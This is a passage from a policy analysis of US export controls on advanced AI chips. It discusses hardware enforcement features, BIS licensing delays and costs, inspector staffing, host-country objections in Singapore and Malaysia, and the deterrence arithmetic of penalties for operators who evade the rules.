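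His precedent is a 2016 rule that exempts sensitive data from some export restrictions if the sender encrypts it well enough. Cloud companies now advertise services that meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect because someone who steals encrypted data doesn't have the key, while a smuggler has the whole chip and can study it for months.

Burga would not export even certified chips to China or Russia, since a government with the chips in hand might defeat any of the features. An older CSIS study, *Digitizing Export Controls*, takes a similar view of products that check their users' identity and report how they are used. It predicts that such protection would weaken over time, providing "delay, not denial", but argues that a delay could still be worthwhile. It also suggests that this protection might let BIS approve some sales it would otherwise refuse, such as machine tools too sensitive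 to export under a system of quarterly reports.

Supporters of stricter denial would answer that delaying a rival military power is not enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, takes a hard line on licensing in general. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said that BIS had "rubber-stamped" licenses before the Trump administration, even for companies on the Entity List. But six months earlier, his agency had replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review.

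### Whether conditions drive buyers to Chinese suppliers

Industry groups and some researchers argue that heavy conditions make buyers look for another supplier. The 2025 CSIS paper cites the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the US could control the jets through their software. Cost was another reason, so the example is weaker evidence that conditions drive buyers away. The older CSIS study describes a closer precedent, in which tight American export rules on night vision goggles helped foreign manufacturers grow.

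However, buyers put up with a lot when they have no alternative. Experts interviewed for that study said that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had judged that extra production capacity was worth tolerating an invasive surveillance tool.

For the next few years, the shortage of Chinese chips weakens the industry's case in Southeast Asia. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, China could have bought nearly 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its factories were expected to make in 2026. That puts Chinese production below 500,000, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. A Malaysian operator that refused American conditions would struggle to find thousands of equivalent chips elsewhere.

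The argument is stronger in China, but American conditions are only part of the reason China is turning to its own chips. Beijing has reportedly approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. The institute adds that each new layer of American monitoring gives the Chinese government more reason to worry about spying and to rely on its own chips. Lighter conditions might slow that shift a little, but Beijing wants it anyway.

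### Waiting times and compliance costs

A company that has to apply for a license pays for it mostly in time. By law BIS has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. Estimates of the actual wait differ widely:

| Measure | Wait |
| --- | --- |
| Official average, 2023 | 38 days |
| Official average, 2025 | 62 days |
| Chip companies' average for exports to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days |
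| Average reported by 56% of firms in a 2026 survey | More than 180 days |
| Average reported by 33% of firms in the same survey | More than 300 days |

The official figures appear in *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a report from the US-China Business Council, a group of American companies that do business in China. The chip companies' figure comes from their trade association, as cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The survey is CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. It had only 31 substantive responses, and firms with stalled applications were probably more likely to answer, so it may overstate delays. The official average may understate them if it counts only finished applications, because some of the council's members report applications pending for one to two years.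 None of these figures is specific to AI chips.

Waiting for chips can cost an operator more than the access controls. Suppose it has a building ready for 10,000 H100s and will rent them at $2 per chip-hour. It would miss out on about $30 million in rent over 62 days, and about $86 million over 180 days. Some of that rent is only postponed, but the operator has to pay for the building in the meantime. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects the November rule to delay new projects in the region by months. He says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that financing is also delayed if lenders don't know when the chips will arrive.

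By comparison, suppose the same operator hires ten people at $150,000 each to trace owners, approve requests and review logs. They would cost $1.5 million a year, less than 1% of the $175 million the chips would earn if fully rented. An operator with 200 chips would earn $3.5 million, and two such employees would cost about 9% of that. Strict access controls would therefore favor large operators, unless small ones could share an outside firm.

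Location checks are cheaper still. The 2025 CSIS paper estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the network of 100 to 500 landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At about $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Burga's figures, the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's tool covers would be worth $2.5 billion. The top estimate for a year of the server network is 0.5% of that. The paper regards the loss of buyers' trust as a greater harm, which is harder to measure.

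### Inspectors and analysts

BIS had about 500 staff at the start of 2026, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). Its staff enforce export rules on everything from aircraft to semiconductors, and several longtime officials had left during the previous year.

BIS has few inspectors abroad, called export control officers. There were 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the agency's latest budget request starts from 25 and aims for more than 65. BIS processed nearly 38,000 license applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85%, or about 32,000. If 25 officers tried to check one year's approvals, each would have about 1,300 to cover, or five every working day. With 65 officers, each would have about 500. Either way, BIS can check only a small sample, and chips are only some of the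 licensed goods it has to choose from.

The administration wants more staff for BIS than Congress has funded. BIS (2025) requested $303 million for fiscal 2026 and received $235 million. For 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions. Of the $215 million increase, $151.9 million would go to 290 new agents and the extra officers abroad. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* points out that BIS's statement on the request does not mention building up licensing. BIS could find more violations while honest exporters wait as long as before, or longer now that licenses are required for five more countries.

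Someone also has to analyze the data that the controls produce. Most of the current and former officials interviewed for the older CSIS study thought the licensing agencies had neither the capacity nor the technical skill to analyze streams of data from exported products. One former official, speaking as an ordinary armed investigator, asked "how do I know what all these 1s and 0s mean?" The interviewees preferred that the manufacturer analyze the data and report anything suspicious, and that the government decide how to respond.

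Nvidia's new monitoring requirement comes close to that arrangement. BIS does not have to handle the data itself, but it depends on reports from a company that would lose any customer it reported.

### Objections from host countries

A rule that made operators keep logs for American inspectors would apply to data centers in other countries. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government responded to the November rule by describing the country as a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

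Wong also said that his government tracks how chips are used in Singapore's own data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed". Few of the chips sold through Singapore go to those data centers. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but the country uses only about 1% of the chips. An accurate Singaporean register could therefore still miss nearly all of the chips that worry the US government.

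Malaysia has been less defensive. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the American rule. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require operators to disclose chip imports and electricity use, which would go beyond Johari's earlier request that Nvidia name its buyers.

Neither government has agreed to keep access logs for BIS, and BIS has not asked them to. A host country might be more willing to hold the logs itself and answer specific American questions. BIS would then have to trust the host government's answers, which would be difficult where its officials fear scaring off investment.

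European customers might object more strongly. The older CSIS study found that European companies usually insisted on disabling tracking in American products because they feared it would give the National Security Agency access. The study also raised the question of reciprocity. If American chips in Malaysian data centers report to the U.S. government, other governments may want machines from their own countries to report to them from the United States. Several of the experts interviewed were alarmed at the idea of Chinese products doing this.

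The November rule gives host countries another reason to be wary. It exempts American-headquartered buyers from the new country licenses, so a Malaysian bank can rent from an American cloud company with little trouble but may wait months for chips of its own. Hendrichs told CNA that telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects were among those most affected, because they want to own their chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department may also use import restrictions or additions to the Entity List to put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion.

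### What "technically enforceable" means without a penalty

BIS has attached reporting conditions to exports before. The older CSIS study describes machine tool licenses that required the buyer to print out details of what the machine was doing and send them to BIS, where they waited for review. The machine would have kept running even if the printouts showed misuse.

Access logs don't enforce export controls if nobody reads them, and neither do annual audits if failing them has no consequences. Guccione's phrase "technically enforceable" fits only the controls that block something, and even those need someone to maintain them. Operators want security keys to stop phishers, so the keys will work even if no regulator visits, but a quota system will block a restricted company from getting more chips only as long as the operator leaves the rule switched on.

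Whether an operator that wants to cheat is deterred depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Renting 758 H100s to a restricted company would bring in about $13.3 million a year. Suppose that BIS can fine the operator twice that amount, or $26.6 million, and that the chance of detection is 25%, which is Epoch AI's guess for smuggling. The expected fine is then about $6.6 million. That would deter an operator that keeps 30% of the rent as profit ($4 million) but not one that keeps 60% ($8 million). If independent checks raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected fine would be $13.3 million, the same as the year's rent, so even an operator with no costs would expect to gain nothing.

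Logs help by raising the chance of detection, but they do nothing if BIS cannot collect the fine, for example from a shell company with no American assets. The remaining penalty is then the loss of future chips.

BIS has sometimes been slow to impose even that penalty. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren complained that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

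A chip that stopped working without a valid permit would come closest to enforcing a restriction by itself. Burga includes this among his security features but expects some of them to need years of research before companies can build them securely. Even then, someone would have to decide who gets a permit and would need to know who owns the customer.
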